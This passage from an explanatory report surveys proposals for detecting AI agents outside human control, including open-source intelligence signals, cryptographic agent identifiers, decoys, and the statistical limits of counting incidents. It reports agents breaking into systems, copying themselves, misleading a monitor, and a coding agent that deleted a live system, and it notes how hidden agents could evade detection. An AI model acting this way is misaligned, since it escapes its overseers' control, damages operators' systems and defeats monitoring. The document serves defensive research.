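Bollinger and colleagues ask how much an investigator could learn without access to these private records. They adapt open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from publicly available information, to the search for AI systems outside human control. Drawing on published research and 14 expert interviews, they consider two threats. One is an agent that escapes and acquires resources. The other is an agent that an organisation deployed legitimately but that goes beyond its intended role. The paper rates 12 signals that might reveal them:

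| Signal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Far more work, or far more skill, than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other infrastructure | Low; high with a regulator's access | High |
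| Purchases, budgets and official filings | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical patterns in agents' infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

The paper prioritizes collecting users' transcripts, searching for unexpected connections or copies, and comparing what an agent tells its operators with what it does. The search for copies would use public records, including logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption and archives of past domain name lookups. For example, if a dozen sites with nearly identical settings appeared at several cloud companies overnight, an analyst could investigate whether one program had created them. An agent that only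 makes outbound connections from a server it has taken over might not appear in these records.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects published transcripts, and Bollinger and colleagues say it has documented hundreds of incidents. This work is the nearest thing to a trial of the approach, but a count of incidents found doesn't show how many the method missed. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks "have not been validated against real-world incidents." Their paper appeared in June 2026, just before most of the disclosures described here.

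An outsider could have found the messages on the German wiki, and Mythos 5's package during the hour it was online. But the main evidence of Opus 4.7's break-in at the company was in the company's own systems and Anthropic's transcripts, which a public search couldn't reach.

The main objection is that the best evidence isn't public. The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to model providers, but ordinary outsiders can't see most of it. Published transcripts are easier to collect, but they exist only if a user talks to the agent and posts the conversation, and an unauthorised agent on a server may have no user.

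Bollinger and colleagues accept that searches of public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They argue that such searches still complement private monitoring, can be done independently of governments and AI companies, and can help make the case for giving regulators access to closed records. They would also put near-term effort into looking for deployed agents that exceed their role. In December 2025, for example, an AWS coding agent asked to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Their defence of the programme is reasonable, but an agent like that is much easier to find than a hidden one, because its owner knows it exists.

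### Agent identities and layered detection

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose "detection-in-depth," which combines several kinds of monitoring. One layer identifies an agent, another observes what it does inside a network, and another combines reports from different organisations.

The identity layer would give agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, a permanent identifier that others can verify cryptographically. In practice, it could work like this:

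1. The company that provides an agent issues it an identifier with a digital signature, which others can check but can't easily forge.
2. The agent presents the identifier when it contacts, say, a power company.
3. The power company checks the signature and logs the identifier with the agent's requests.
4. If the same identifier appears in suspicious activity elsewhere, the organisations can connect the events.

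An unauthorised agent need not carry an identifier, so the proposal also uses other layers that rely on an agent's actions instead of its claimed identity. These include decoy systems designed to attract attacking agents, and AI triage of the alerts that monitoring produces. The sharing layer would add a common format for alerts and an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could pool their evidence.

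Identifiers might also help defenders find agents that don't have them. Suppose authorised agents make 10,000 visits a day to a company's systems, and a hidden agent makes one. If 99% of the authorised visits carry identifiers, the hidden agent's visit is one of 101 without them. If 99.9% do, it is one of 11, which staff could check individually. But this works only if the company can tell that a visit comes from an agent, and a hidden agent using a backup program's credential would look like the backup program.

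An identifier could also be lost when an agent works from another company's computers. OpenAI's agents carried out much of their attack on Hugging Face from another company's container, and programs there wouldn't necessarily have had an identifier issued by OpenAI.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues say knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking." They recommend that organisations already running decoys start collecting data on agents, and that governments and philanthropists fund research on decoys designed for agents. Until that work produces results, nobody can say how much each layer would add.

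### Why these cases give no detection rate

A detection rate needs a count of all incidents, including those nobody has discovered, which are missing here just as they are from breach statistics. Statisticians can sometimes estimate such a total by searching twice. If the two searches are independent and each incident is equally likely to be found, the total is approximately

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of incidents that each search found, and *m* is the number that both found. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its widened search found those three and one more, which gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. This would mean that no incidents remain to be found.

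But the searches weren't independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the wider search, and both searches relied on AI to review transcripts. If a model's reasoning misled the AI reviewers, as Mythos 5's misled one of Anthropic's monitors, both searches could have missed the same incident.

The cases aren't independent either. Irregular described Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and OpenAI's incident came from the same testing environment. Counting these as separate tests of three companies' monitoring would give one supplier's mistake too much weight. They also came to light within two weeks of one another largely because one disclosure prompted people to look. Companies that didn't search their logs, or that searched and published nothing, aren't counted.

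Most known cases also come from training or testing, where someone could review a transcript, which the owner of a captured server usually can't do. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents, so even a complete count of cases like these would provide little evidence about agents that try to hide.
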